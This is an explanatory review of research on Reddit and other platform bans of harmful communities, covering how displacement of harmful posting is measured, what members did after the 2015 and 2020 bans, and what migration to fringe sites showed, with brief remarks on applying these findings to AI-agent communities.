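# Do community bans reduce harmful activity or move it elsewhere? The evidence from human platforms and what it implies for AI-agent communities

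## What is a community ban, and how can its effect be counted?

In a community ban, a platform closes a whole forum or group that it hosts. Platforms do this when a group's members persistently break the rules together, so that deleting single posts achieves little. Most of the research concerns Reddit, a discussion site made up of topic forums called subreddits, each run by volunteer moderators. Reddit closed five subreddits for harassment in 2015 and about 2,000 in June 2020, when it changed its rules to forbid hateful content. Facebook removed 1,500 pages and groups connected with the QAnon conspiracy theory in 2020.

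A ban empties the forum, but people disagree about what the members do afterwards. Harm falls if they give up or behave better, but if they carry on somewhere else, the result is displacement, criminology's term for harmful activity that appears in one place because someone stopped it in another.

### What the platform closes and what it leaves open

A community ban closes a community but often leaves every member's account in place. Russo, Verginer and colleagues (2022), in *Spillover of Antisocial Behavior from Fringe Platforms*, describe it as making a community unreachable "without necessarily banning its individual users". Someone who wrote only in the closed forum can still log in with the same name and history and use every other forum on the site. Reddit's 2020 ban worked this way, so Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, could follow the same accounts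 before and after it.

Unlike a community ban, an account ban removes a single account and leaves the forum open. Its effectiveness depends on how hard it is for the user to open another account.

A quarantine keeps a forum open but makes it harder to find. Reddit introduced quarantines in August 2015 (Fortune, 2015). Visitors see a warning page and must choose to continue, and the forum disappears from search results and from the feeds of popular posts. A quarantine therefore mainly affects people who are not yet members. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) found that the flow of new users fell by 79.5% in r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist forum, and by 58% in r/The_Donald, a forum for Donald Trump's supporters. It also found that the level of misogyny and racism among existing members hardly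 changed.

A whole website can lose its hosting when the outside companies that rent it servers and other services stop serving it, as Amazon did with the social network Parler. Every forum on the site then goes offline at once, harmful or not. Deplatforming is the general word for all of these removals. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2024) quotes a dictionary definition that covers only the removal of a registered user, but researchers also apply the word to communities and whole sites.

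Platforms often use several measures in turn, so it may not be obvious when a ban began. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019, stopped most of its users from posting in February 2020 and deleted it in June 2020, long after the members had moved to their own website. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) counts from February because counting from June would have measured the closure of an inactive forum.

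### What members can do next

When a forum closes, a member can leave the platform, stay and behave differently, stay and carry on as before in another forum, or move to another site. Those who carry on may join an existing forum (a receiving forum) or start a copy of the old one. After Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking overweight people, its members set up r/fatpeoplehate1, r/fatpeoplehate2 and several more. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) reports that Reddit banned these copies or they died out within weeks.

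Co-active users post on both the old platform and the new site, so a count that treats "stayed" and "moved" as mutually exclusive will be wrong. Users may also move more than once. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) notes that QAnon followers went from Reddit to Voat, a site with a similar layout, and later from Voat to Poal.

Leaving the platform is the hardest response to observe, because the owner of an account that stops posting may be writing under another name, on the same site or a different one. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) reports that usually only a small share of users abandon the platform after forum bans, while most continue in different subreddits.

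### Adding up the harm

For any one place, the number of harmful posts in a week is a product:

harmful posts = active members × posts per member × share of posts that are harmful

The total effect of a ban is the change in this number, summed over all the places where the members write. A ban can raise some of the three factors and lower others, and these changes can differ from place to place, so studying one factor in one place is not enough to determine the total effect.

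In an invented example, members of a banned forum respond in different ways. Of the forum's 1,000 members, 700 stay on the platform and write in other forums, 150 move to a new site, and 150 stop posting.

| | Active members | Posts per member per week | Harmful share | Harmful posts per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: the forum | 1,000 | 10 | 30% | 3,000 |
| After: other forums on the old platform | 700 | 8 | 5% | 280 |
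| After: the new site | 150 | 20 | 50% | 1,500 |

The total falls by 41%, from 3,000 to 1,780. The displacement ratio is the increase in harmful activity elsewhere divided by the decrease where the ban was made. The old platform loses 2,720 harmful posts and the new site gains 1,500, so the ratio is 0.55, meaning that 55 harmful posts turned up outside the platform for every hundred that disappeared from it. A ratio of 0 means no displacement, 1 means that displacement cancelled the whole reduction, and anything above 1 means that the ban increased harmful activity overall. The boundary has to be stated because the ratio depends on it. If "where the ban was made" means the forum alone, the 280 posts in other forums also count as displaced and the ratio rises to 0.59, although the total still falls by 41%.

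These figures support both of the usual verdicts, that the ban worked and that it radicalised the community. The total fell by two fifths, but the average member of the new site writes ten harmful posts a week, compared with three on the old forum. Individual members may not have become more extreme, however. Suppose the 150 who moved had always written 20 posts a week, half of them harmful. They would then have written 1,500 of the forum's 3,000 harmful posts, and the new site's average would be higher only because the milder members did not come. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a similar pattern for activity in their 2020 study. Users posted more often on the new sites than the average user had on Reddit, but those whom the researchers could trace across both had been unusually active before and now posted less.

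*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which criminologists have used since. It is closely related to the displacement ratio but has the opposite sign. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, interprets a value between 0 and −1 to mean that some crime moved but the scheme still did good, and a value below −1 to mean that displacement erased the gain. Positive values indicate diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in places that the police did not target. The online equivalent would be a neighbouring forum that reduces its own harmful activity for fear of being banned too.

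Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, points out that a displacement ratio does not allow confidence intervals and proposes a difference instead. The ratio also swings widely when the loss in the denominator is small, so the total change should always be reported with it. A more serious problem is that harm can move to places researchers don't measure. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, a review of policing studies, quotes the criminologists Barr and Pease as saying that "no research study, however massive" is likely to resolve the issue. Online, the unmeasured places are private channels. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose two communities partly because they had moved to public websites rather than to scattered groups on the messaging service Telegram. A measured displacement ratio is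 therefore usually a minimum, and the best-studied communities are the ones that were easiest to follow.

A count of posts leaves out the size of their audience. If a post in the invented example has 500 readers on the old platform and 50 on the new site, the number of times harmful posts are read falls from 1.5 million a week to 215,000. That is a drop of 86%, more than twice the fall in posts. In their 2024 study of 101 banned influencers, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured attention directly and estimated that after twelve months Google searches for them were down 63% and views of their Wikipedia pages were down 43%. Attention is a poor measure of other harms, however, because a harassment campaign, for example, needs a few determined participants and hardly any readers.

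### Estimating what would have happened without the ban

A plain before-and-after count credits the ban with everything else that changed in the same weeks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing corrects for this in its formula for total net effect:

total net effect = [R_before × (C_after / C_before) − R_after] + [D_before × (C_after / C_before) − D_after]

R is the count in the target area, D the count in the area that may receive displaced crime, and C the count in a control area. If harmful posts in comparable forums had risen by 10% over the period of the example, the 3,000 weekly posts would have grown to 3,300 without a ban, and the ban would have prevented 1,520 posts a week instead of 1,220. The estimate therefore depends on finding a fair comparison.

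In **matching**, the researcher pairs each member of the banned forum with an outsider who looked similar before the ban. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017) paired users by account age, the score others had given their comments, and number of posts. After the ban, 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's members became inactive, but so did 10% of their counterparts, which suggests that some members would have left anyway. The main weakness of matching is that it cannot account for differences missing from the data, such as commitment to a cause.

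Researchers also use "matching" to mean finding identical usernames on two sites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues traced 8,651 people from r/The_Donald to the new site this way, around 20% of the new site's users. This method misses anyone who picked a new name, and Russo and colleagues note that people who keep their names are more active than those who change them.

**Difference-in-differences** subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among the members:

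effect = (members after − members before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

If the members' slurs fall from 10 to 4 per thousand comments while the comparison group's fall from 5 to 4, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 5, not 6. This method cancels out lasting differences between the groups, but it assumes that without the ban both would have changed by the same amount, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the groups' trends were parallel before the ban, but not whether they would have stayed parallel without it. The timing of a ban can make this assumption doubtful. Reddit's 2020 ban fell in the weeks of protest after the killing of George Floyd, and members of political forums may have reacted to these events differently from everyone else.

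An **interrupted time series** needs no comparison group. The researcher fits a trend to the period before the ban, extends it past the date of the ban and measures how far the real figures depart from it. This suits receiving forums, which have few good counterparts. However, any other event at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the ban. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) acknowledges this weakness in its own results. For example, three weeks after r/fatpeoplehate closed, Reddit dismissed an employee on whom many moderators relied, and 2,278 subreddits shut down in protest. In the quarantine study, Chandrasekharan and colleagues guarded against this problem by adding 100 control subreddits for each forum.

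### Deciding which posts are harmful

People can't read a hundred million posts, so software has to label them. One method is to count slurs and similar terms from a **word list**. For the 2017 study, Chandrasekharan and colleagues had a program pick the 100 terms most distinctive of each banned forum, then read samples in context and kept 18 for r/fatpeoplehate and 23 for r/CoonTown, a racist forum. The method is transparent and needs little computation, so Di Lizia and Shevchenko could search 1.8 billion comments with a ready-made list of slurs. Word lists miss new code words and contempt expressed in ordinary words. A list drawn from a forum's own slang can also mislead, because members may stop using the slang after the forum closes but keep the attitude.

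A **toxicity score** is an automatic rating of how rude or hostile a text is. The standard tool has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that returns a number between 0 and 1. It detects insults that are missing from word lists, but it measures rudeness more than hatred. Di Lizia and Shevchenko cite an obscene insult to a politician that scored 0.99 but contained no hate speech. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, add that the tool rates each text without its context, flags African-American English too often, and gave different scores after Jigsaw retrained it without notice. When other researchers rescored a standard set of texts with a later version, 49% fewer were rated toxic. A study can still compare posts from before and after a ban if it scores them all with one version. Comparing scores between studies is riskier,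 and it will soon be impossible to check old scores, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

The choice of measure can determine whether a ban appears to work. If a member stops using slurs but keeps swearing at people, their count of words on the list falls while their toxicity score barely improves.

### When the members are programs

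Studies of human forums treat automated accounts as noise. Di Lizia and Shevchenko discarded about 300 million comments from accounts that had posted in two subreddits at the same instant, a sign of a bot. In an agent community, a forum or group whose members are mostly AI agents, that filter would discard the accounts being studied. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that acts by itself over many steps, for instance by reading a forum and posting on it. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, pays for it and can restart it. Re-instantiation means starting the same agent again under a new account, with its instructions and perhaps its memory. One operator may run fifty accounts and replace any of them within minutes, so the first factor in the accounting, the number of active members, doesn't show how many people are making decisions. The operator also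 decides whether an agent leaves the platform.

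## Do members of a banned community behave better on the same platform?

Reddit closed forums in 2015 and 2020 but left their members' accounts open, so researchers could compare what the same accounts wrote elsewhere on the site before and after the closures. Their estimates of how much behavior improved range from 4% to 91%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted.

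### The closures of 2015

Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate (more than 150,000 subscribers) in June 2015 and r/CoonTown (more than 20,000) that August. Chandrasekharan and colleagues analyzed more than 100 million posts and comments from that year. They defined a member as anyone who had posted at least five times in one of the two forums, which gave them 22,211 members of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 of r/CoonTown.

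The researchers' program chose 100 terms for each forum's word list by comparing the forum's posts with 10 million from all of Reddit. Many of these terms were typical of the members but harmless elsewhere, such as "IQ", "welfare" and "cellulite". Two raters therefore judged every term independently, and a third settled disagreements. The few terms they kept mostly signal hatred, but they are rare, so counts based on them fluctuate a lot. The researchers reported results for both the short lists and the full lists of 100.

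The comparison users had to come from forums that Reddit might also have closed. The team took the 200 forums where the largest percentage of the banned forums' members also posted, and matched each member with the most similar user from a pool of several hundred thousand. Choosing forums by counting hate words would have been circular, because the words came from the banned forums.

| | r/fatpeoplehate members | Comparison users | r/CoonTown members | Comparison users |
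|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped posting after the ban | 21.2% | 10.5% | 19.3% | 15.7% |
| Deleted their account | 12.0% | 11.2% | 21.3% | 13.4% |

The share of members who stopped posting on Reddit was about 11 percentage points above the normal rate for r/fatpeoplehate, but less than 4 points above it for r/CoonTown. Account deletions were clearly above the normal rate only for r/CoonTown. Members who stayed on Reddit posted about as much as their counterparts.

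Before the bans, members used hate words far more often than the comparison users. Afterwards the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for r/CoonTown on the short lists. On the full lists it shrank by 82% and 59%, so the paper's headline figure of "at least 80%" holds for three of the four results. To test whether chance could explain these falls, the team repeated the analysis as if Reddit had closed randomly chosen pairs of comparison forums. Falls as large as the real ones occurred in about 3% of these trials for r/fatpeoplehate and in 1% or fewer for r/CoonTown.

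These figures cover everything the members wrote on Reddit, including their posts in the banned forum. Di Lizia and Shevchenko object that such a count mixes the loss of a place for hateful writing with a change in how people write elsewhere. In their own data on the 2020 closures, members averaged 12.7 slurs per thousand comments in the closed forums and 4.9 on the rest of Reddit. At those rates, someone who had split their comments equally between the two would have gone from 8.8 to 4.9 after the closure, a fall of 44%, without writing any differently in the remaining forums.

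That is still a gain for Reddit, provided that members do not use the same language in its other forums. To check this, Chandrasekharan and colleagues examined receiving forums, defined as those where members had already posted before the ban and at least doubled their activity after it. They found 1,201 of these for r/fatpeoplehate and 275 for r/CoonTown. Neither the incoming members nor the existing users changed their use of hate words by a statistically significant amount.

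Former members of r/fatpeoplehate went to r/RoastMe, where people post photos of themselves and invite insults, and to forums about video games and television series. Most of those from r/CoonTown went to forums where racism was already common, such as r/BlackCrimeMatters. Hate words became more frequent in r/CoonTown's receiving forums after the ban, but similar spikes had occurred before it, and the interrupted time series analysis found no good evidence that the new arrivals caused the increase. Because the frequency varied so much, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The definition of a receiving forum also leaves out any forum that members discovered only after the ban.

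The team suggests that the receiving forums' moderators and established norms restrained the newcomers. Some Reddit users told the team that forums were trying to avoid the attention of the site's administrators at the time, for fear of being banned next. Newcomers also tend to adapt. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) cites earlier research in which people first watched a forum and then matched its level of toxicity.

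The word lists are based on how members wrote before June 2015, so they miss newer slang. They also consist largely of rare words. In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2021) applied the same method of selecting words to forums that Reddit closed in 2020. In five of the groups they studied, the typical member's use of the words fell by 100%, but more than half of the people in each group had used them only one to three times before the ban. Someone who used a word twice in the two months before a ban and never in the two months after may not have changed. An average over thousands of members, like the one in the 2015 study, is less affected by this problem than a figure for the typical member.

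Chandrasekharan and colleagues also could not tell how many of the members who stopped posting had carried on under another name. This is less of a concern for the receiving forums, because a former member who came back there under a new name would have counted as an existing user, and existing users' language did not get measurably worse. Returns under new names to other parts of Reddit remain unmeasured.

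### The closures of 2020

In June 2020, Reddit closed about 2,000 forums under the same policy, which let researchers compare many banned communities. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) followed 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular of these forums, who had commented at least once a month from December 2019 to March 2020. It compared what they wrote outside the banned forums in the seven months before and after the ban. The loss of the forum therefore could not lower the figures by itself, so the objection that Di Lizia and Shevchenko extend to this study does not apply.

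The team scored 16 million comments with Detoxify, a free program whose toxicity scores agreed closely with those of Perspective API on a sample of 10,000 comments. After the ban, 15.6% of the members wrote nothing on Reddit. In 14 of the 15 forums, those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. The median toxicity of those who stayed fell 6.6%, from 0.137 to 0.128.

This first analysis had no comparison group. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, added one of about 17,000 users from three large general forums, r/AskReddit, r/politics and r/worldnews. Only about 2% of these comparison users left. The estimated fall in the members' toxicity was smaller than before, at 4.1%, mainly because the new analysis used means instead of medians. The members' mean toxicity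 fell from 0.147 to 0.141, which is a 4.1% drop even before adjusting for the comparison group, whose toxicity hardly changed.

Some members did become much worse, and extreme cases like these can shift an average. About 5% of those who stayed (some 700 people) raised their average score by more than 0.1. Both papers describe this as a rise of over 70%, measured against a typical member's score rather than each person's own. Very large changes in either direction affected almost 6% of users in the worst-affected banned forum, compared with about 0.2% in the comparison group. The team found the same pattern when they looked only at people who had written steadily before and after the ban, whose averages are less likely to be extreme by chance than those of people who wrote only a few comments.

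Cima and colleagues call these people resentful, but toxicity scores don't measure motive. Users of three general forums are also an imperfect guide to how members of political forums would have reacted to the summer of 2020 without a ban. This minority probably did limited damage. Only 16% of the members who stayed became both more toxic and more active, while 38% became less toxic and less active. Toxic comments also received slightly more approval inside the banned forums than on the rest of Reddit.

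Di Lizia and Shevchenko studied a much larger group, the 189,950 accounts that had commented at least once in any of 112 banned forums between January and March 2020. They too left out everything written in the banned forums. They estimate that the ban reduced slurs by 0.38 per thousand comments, which they describe as a reduction of about 20%. They calculate that percentage from the average for all Reddit users in their data, 1.86 slurs per thousand comments. The reduction is about 10% of the members' own average, which was 3.81.

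The researchers had nearly every comment on Reddit, so they could compare members with other people writing in the same discussion thread. With this comparison, the estimate fell only slightly, to 0.30 slurs per thousand comments, so members did not simply move to politer forums. Stricter moderation of the remaining forums can't explain the result either, since it would have affected everyone in the thread.

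The authors' preferred explanation is that people carry the norms of one forum into others, so closing a toxic forum gradually changes how its members write elsewhere. The decline took about ten weeks to level off, which fits a gradual change. The types of slurs that declined also fit this explanation. Members of banned left-wing forums, where they had mostly encountered misogynistic slurs, cut those slurs most, while members of banned right-wing forums cut antisemitic, homophobic and transphobic ones.

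People who had written only a small share of their comments in the banned forums cut their slurs about as much as people who had spent most of their time there. This is harder to reconcile with lost exposure as the cause, because the second group should then have changed more. The researchers conclude that having any exposure matters more than the amount. Members may also have become more careful because Reddit introduced a general rule against hateful content on the same day. The researchers think this unlikely, since Reddit punished forums rather than individuals, but they cannot rule it out.

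### How many left, and where the others went

The studies of the 2020 closures have conflicting findings on whether members left the platform. Di Lizia and Shevchenko plotted the week in which each account last appeared and saw no higher dropout rate among members of the banned forums than among other users. Many of these members were casual visitors, since the median member had posted just six comments in the banned forums in three months. But even the most committed members left at a weekly rate within half a percentage point of that of other users in the weeks around the ban.

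Part of the gap may come from how Cima and colleagues defined leaving. They counted anyone who had commented between December and June but not afterwards, which includes people who left in April or May. Members of r/The_Donald had a reason to leave early because most had lost the right to post there in February. The forum lost 24% of its regular members, while r/ChapoTrapHouse, the largest left-wing forum, lost 10%. The 15.6% figure therefore probably overstates the effect of the June closure alone.

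Members who stayed did not become noticeably less active. Cima and colleagues found that the number of comments members wrote outside the banned forums fell by 32%, but the comparison group's total also fell, by 28%. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that core members, those who had done the largest share of their commenting in the banned forums, became more active. They report an increase of 10% in their introduction and about 5% in their results. The whole increase came from core members of left-wing forums, who wrote about 15% more, while core members of right-wing forums wrote about as much as before.

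After the bans, left-wing members used roughly 8% fewer slurs per comment, but the core members among them wrote 15% more comments. If the 8% drop also holds for those core members, their total number of slurs on the rest of Reddit rose by about 6%. That increase is small compared with the slurs that disappeared along with their forums, where left-wing members had averaged 23 per thousand comments, versus 7 elsewhere. Within Reddit, the displacement ratio would be slightly above zero for core left-wing members and below zero for core right-wing members, who wrote no more than before and used fewer slurs.

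Some of the extra comments went to forums that members already used occasionally, and some went to forums they first tried in the weeks after the ban. Di Lizia and Shevchenko tested whether members chose substitutes where slurs were common and got no clear answer. They did find that the old communities did not re-form. Former members replied to each other more often for a short time after the ban, probably because they were discussing it, and then the rate returned to its earlier trend. Other users did not reply to them more often than before, which leaves little opportunity for the members' habits to spread.

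### Differences between communities

Trujillo and colleagues wanted to know whether different communities respond differently, and they avoided having to decide what counts as hateful. They studied the same 15 forums that Cima and colleagues later used. For each forum, a program found the 100 words that were most over-represented there in comparison with 70 million comments from across Reddit, after discarding the 10,000 most common words. The result is a signature of the group, in the way that "slapshot" would mark a hockey forum, and a platform could use such signatures to look for AI agents that return under new accounts. The team then compared the 60 days before the ban with the 60 days after it for each forum's 100 most active members and for 1,000 others chosen at random. They scored each person's use of the words as follows:

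change = (rate after − rate before) / (rate after + rate before)

A score of −1 means that the person stopped using the words altogether, and 0 means no change.

In every forum, the most active members reduced their activity more than the others. The drop was steepest in forums that openly promoted white supremacy or fascism, where the most active members' typical output fell to less than a third of its earlier level. Vocabulary scores in these forums were around −0.2 to −0.3. The paper calls that a modest decrease, but a score of −0.25 corresponds to a 40% fall. In forums for dark jokes, members hardly changed their activity or their vocabulary. In forums that mocked political activism, the most active members wrote less.

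Members of r/The_Donald showed no significant fall in vocabulary. This may be weak evidence about the effect of bans, because most members had been unable to post in the forum for months, so the 60 days "before" the ban came after it had effectively closed. The data on the other forums have a related problem. The public archive of Reddit comments has nothing from the banned forums after early April 2020, as Di Lizia and Shevchenko point out. Trujillo and colleagues used the same archive, so their "before" period probably contains only what members wrote elsewhere.

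They also left out anyone who wrote no comments after the ban, which hides part of the ban's effect on forums where many members left. They dropped 257 of the 1,000 randomly chosen members of r/DebateAltRight, a far-right forum, for this reason, compared with 94 for r/The_Donald. Each of their categories contains only two to four forums, so the differences between categories are suggestive at best.

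Many members can leave after a ban without the rest becoming less toxic, as the forum-by-forum results of Cima and colleagues show. Around 31% of the regular members of r/DebateAltRight left, but the toxicity of those who stayed barely changed. At r/GenderCritical, a feminist forum hostile to transgender people, 32% left and the toxicity of the rest fell more than in any of the other 14 forums. A platform that looked only at the members who stayed would see almost no effect from the r/DebateAltRight ban.

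### Members who sought a way out

Members can also move to a forum that helps them leave the movement. On Reddit, r/exredpill supports people who want to leave the manosphere, a group of anti-feminist movements. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* examines how r/exredpill changed after Reddit closed two manosphere forums, r/Braincels in October 2019 and r/MGTOW in August 2021. The researchers used 48 forums with a similar audience, such as r/Conservative and r/cigars, to forecast how r/exredpill would have developed without the bans, then compared the forecast with what happened over the following 120 days.

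| Change in r/exredpill | After the r/Braincels ban | After the r/MGTOW ban |
|---|---|---|
| Posts and comments | +88% | +65% |
| People posting for the first time | +174% (87 people) | +32% (167 people) |
| First-time posters from the manosphere forums | +95% (46 people) | +23% (21 people) |

The percentages are large because r/exredpill was small. The data contain 50,379 users of r/Braincels, so the 46 additional arrivals are fewer than one in a thousand. The paper also gives a much higher share, 4.7%, for manosphere members with five or more posts who also wrote in r/exredpill. This is hard to reconcile with its own table, where 4.7% of the manosphere users would be more than the 12,720 people listed for r/exredpill. After the r/MGTOW ban, most of the additional newcomers had never posted in the manosphere forums. They may have read those forums without posting, or heard about r/exredpill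 because of the ban.

The evidence suggests that this influx was not an attack on the recovery forum. Neither toxicity nor the share of deleted comments rose after either ban. Two of the authors read 200 comments by newcomers and arrivals from the manosphere forums and found that 94% neither supported the manosphere nor attacked the recovery forum. A language model classified 97% of the arrivals' comments as within the forum's rules.

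Quarantines had no comparable effect. Arrivals rose by about 25% after Reddit quarantined r/Braincels and r/TheRedPill in 2018, but the authors treat this as a probable fluke because it was the only positive result among six tests. They suggest that a ban breaks up friendships within a group and so exposes members to other views, whereas a quarantine leaves the group intact. The study followed the arrivals for only four months, so it is unknown whether they gave up their beliefs for good. Even so, the result is a reason to check where members go before treating every move as displacement, since a member who moves to a recovery forum doesn't bring harmful activity along.

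### Where the findings agree and where they diverge

The four studies that measured members' language used different measures, and only the study of 2015 clearly included comments from the banned forums in its pre-ban figures.

| Study | Forums | What it measured | Banned forum's comments included? | Change among members who stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekharan and colleagues | 2 | Hate words typical of the forum | Yes | −81% and −91% (short lists); −59% and −82% (full lists) |
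| Di Lizia and Shevchenko | 112 | Slurs from a general list | No | About −10% of the members' own rate |
| Cima and colleagues | 15 | Toxicity score | No | −4% |
| Trujillo and colleagues | 15 | Words distinctive of the forum | Probably very few | From almost none to about −40%, depending on the forum |

All four studies found that members on average became milder, or at least no worse, on the platform that closed their forum. The main exception is co-active users, who can become more toxic on the old platform once they also post on a fringe site. The studies that looked at the forums members moved to on the same platform found no measurable deterioration there. The best-supported benefit of a ban is that it removes a place where people wrote far worse things than they did elsewhere on the site. Their behaviour elsewhere on the site also improved, but only slightly, probably by between 4%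 and 10%. The estimates of 80% or more should not be read as a measure of how much members reformed.

Departures and activity vary far more. Excess departures range from none to about 14 in every hundred members, depending on the forums and how leaving is defined. Among members who stayed, activity rose for those from left-wing forums, held steady for those from right-wing ones, and collapsed for the leading members of the most extreme groups. The commitment of a particular forum's members would predict the result there better than any of these averages.

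All of this evidence comes from Reddit, where volunteers already moderated the forums that members moved to. In 2015, Reddit also closed copies of the banned forums before they could grow. A site without moderators in its other forums, or one that left the copies open, might see more of the old behaviour return. The studies also don't cover what members did after leaving Reddit, and in nearly all the forums in the 2020 data, those who left had been more toxic than those who stayed.

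## What happens on the platforms that members move to?

Members who leave Reddit after a ban tend to go to sites with little moderation. In the communities researchers have followed there, fewer people write than before, but each writes more and their posts are often more toxic. Some members also keep using Reddit, and in three communities these people became more toxic on Reddit than members who stayed only on Reddit.

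### Who moves

The share of members who move varies widely between communities. In *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) compared r/fatpeoplehate, which Reddit closed in 2015, with r/GreatAwakening, Reddit's largest QAnon forum, which it closed in September 2018. Members of both forums went to Voat. The researchers counted everyone who had posted in each forum in the six months before its ban. They estimated how many of these people joined Voat by counting new accounts in the corresponding Voat forums over the next six months and subtracting the number that would normally have joined. They then used matching usernames on the two sites to work out what share of the arrivals still wrote on Reddit.

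| Estimated share of members | r/fatpeoplehate | r/GreatAwakening |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on Reddit only | 65% | 17% |
| Used both Reddit and Voat | 15% | 41% |
| Left Reddit for Voat | 4% | 32% |
| Left Reddit and did not join Voat | 16% | 10% |

These figures probably overstate the movement from r/GreatAwakening. They rest on the assumption that every extra newcomer on Voat had posted in the closed forum, but only 24,569 people posted in r/GreatAwakening, which had 71,000 subscribers. Some of the newcomers had probably only read the forum, and others may have found QAnon elsewhere. By 2018, Voat had also grown from the very small site it was in 2015, and it already had QAnon forums.

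The researchers think that a conspiracy theory becomes part of its followers' identity, while mocking overweight people was a casual pastime for most of r/fatpeoplehate. As evidence, they linked members who had commented on the same posts and checked whether those links reappeared on Voat. Among the traced members of r/GreatAwakening, 16.7% of links did, far more than chance would produce. Among those of r/fatpeoplehate, 9.4% did, which chance could explain.

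The more extreme members of a banned community are more likely to move. Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities*, traced 2,740 of 12,053 active members of r/The_Donald to its new site and 916 of 8,168 from r/fatpeoplehate to Voat. In both communities, those who moved had used more toxic and more emotional language on Reddit and had posted in a narrower range of forums. For r/The_Donald, a 20% higher toxicity score was associated with an 8% higher probability of moving. Contact with members who were already on the new site did not predict who would move, but it did predict who would write on both platforms. Among those who moved from r/The_Donald, the more toxic people were also more likely to stop using Reddit.

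People who have lost or given up their old platform are also more active on the new one than people who use both. Monti and colleagues found that members of r/GreatAwakening who left Reddit wrote 16.1 messages a month on Voat, compared with 13.3 for those who used both sites. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found a much larger gap on Gettr, a social network that attracted people banned from Twitter. On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on Gettr, compared with 10% of users who still had their Twitter accounts. The banned users may have been unusually active before Twitter banned them, but their activity on Gettr was close to the other group's activity on Twitter.

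### Fewer people, more posts from each

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured how much activity survived when r/The_Donald and r/Incels moved off Reddit. r/Incels was a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believe their looks condemn them to loneliness. Reddit closed it in November 2017. Leaders of both communities set up their own websites and encouraged members to follow. The researchers collected everything members posted in the forums during the 120 days before the move and on the new websites during the 120 days after.

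The estimated effect is the gap, on the day of the move, between two straight lines, one fitted to the daily figures before the move and the other to those after it. Both lines leave out the 15 turbulent days on either side of the move. The percentages below give the gap as a share of the average for the period before the move.

| Change at the move | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Active users per day | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
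| People posting for the first time, per day | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |
| Posts per day | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| Daily posts per active user | +1.1 (+31%) | +7.4 (+123%) |

Falls of more than 100% are possible because r/Incels was growing quickly and, by the time of the ban, its activity was well above the average for the preceding months. Its daily active users fell from about 960 just before the move to about 180 just after it, according to the fitted lines.

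The number of posts recovered more than the number of users. Over the full 120 days, r/Incels had about 358,000 posts from 18,088 users before the ban, and its new site had about 411,000 posts from 2,270 users afterwards. Gaps in the archive make the Reddit figure somewhat too low, so the two totals are best read as roughly equal. For r/The_Donald, posts fell by about 10%, from 2.95 million to 2.67 million, while users fell by half.

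Whether the r/Incels ban reduced posting depends on what would have happened without it. If the forum had kept growing at its pre-ban rate, it would have produced about 720,000 posts in the four months after the ban, and the new site fell 43% short of that. Compared with the four months before the ban, posting hardly fell. On the site that replaced r/The_Donald, much of the recovery in posting came after the killing of George Floyd on 25 May 2020. With the period after 24 May left out, posting no longer showed a significant upward trend.

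The new sites' users were more active on average because the less active members had not moved. In the 120 days before the move, users of r/The_Donald wrote an average of 37 posts each, while those whom the researchers could trace to the new site wrote 127. For r/Incels, the figures were 20 and 320. After moving, the traced members of r/The_Donald posted about 43% less than before, and those of r/Incels about 31% less.

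The 25% of traced members who had been most active on Reddit cut their posting by about three quarters, while the least active 25% roughly doubled theirs. The researchers take this as a sign that the ban did not make the most dedicated members more active. But part of this pattern would appear even without a ban, because people tend to become less active after an unusually busy period, and a member who had posted only once on Reddit could not post less and still count as traced.

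Both communities had more trouble recruiting newcomers after leaving Reddit, where millions of people could come across them. The researchers conclude that a platform should act early, while a community is small and has fewer members who could found a successor.

### How a smaller community can become more extreme

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured toxicity in posts that mentioned one of the community's usual targets, such as Democrats for r/The_Donald or feminism for r/Incels. They counted a post as toxic if Perspective API scored it above 0.80. The toxic share of these posts rose from roughly 2% to 3% when the r/The_Donald community moved. It did not change significantly for r/Incels.

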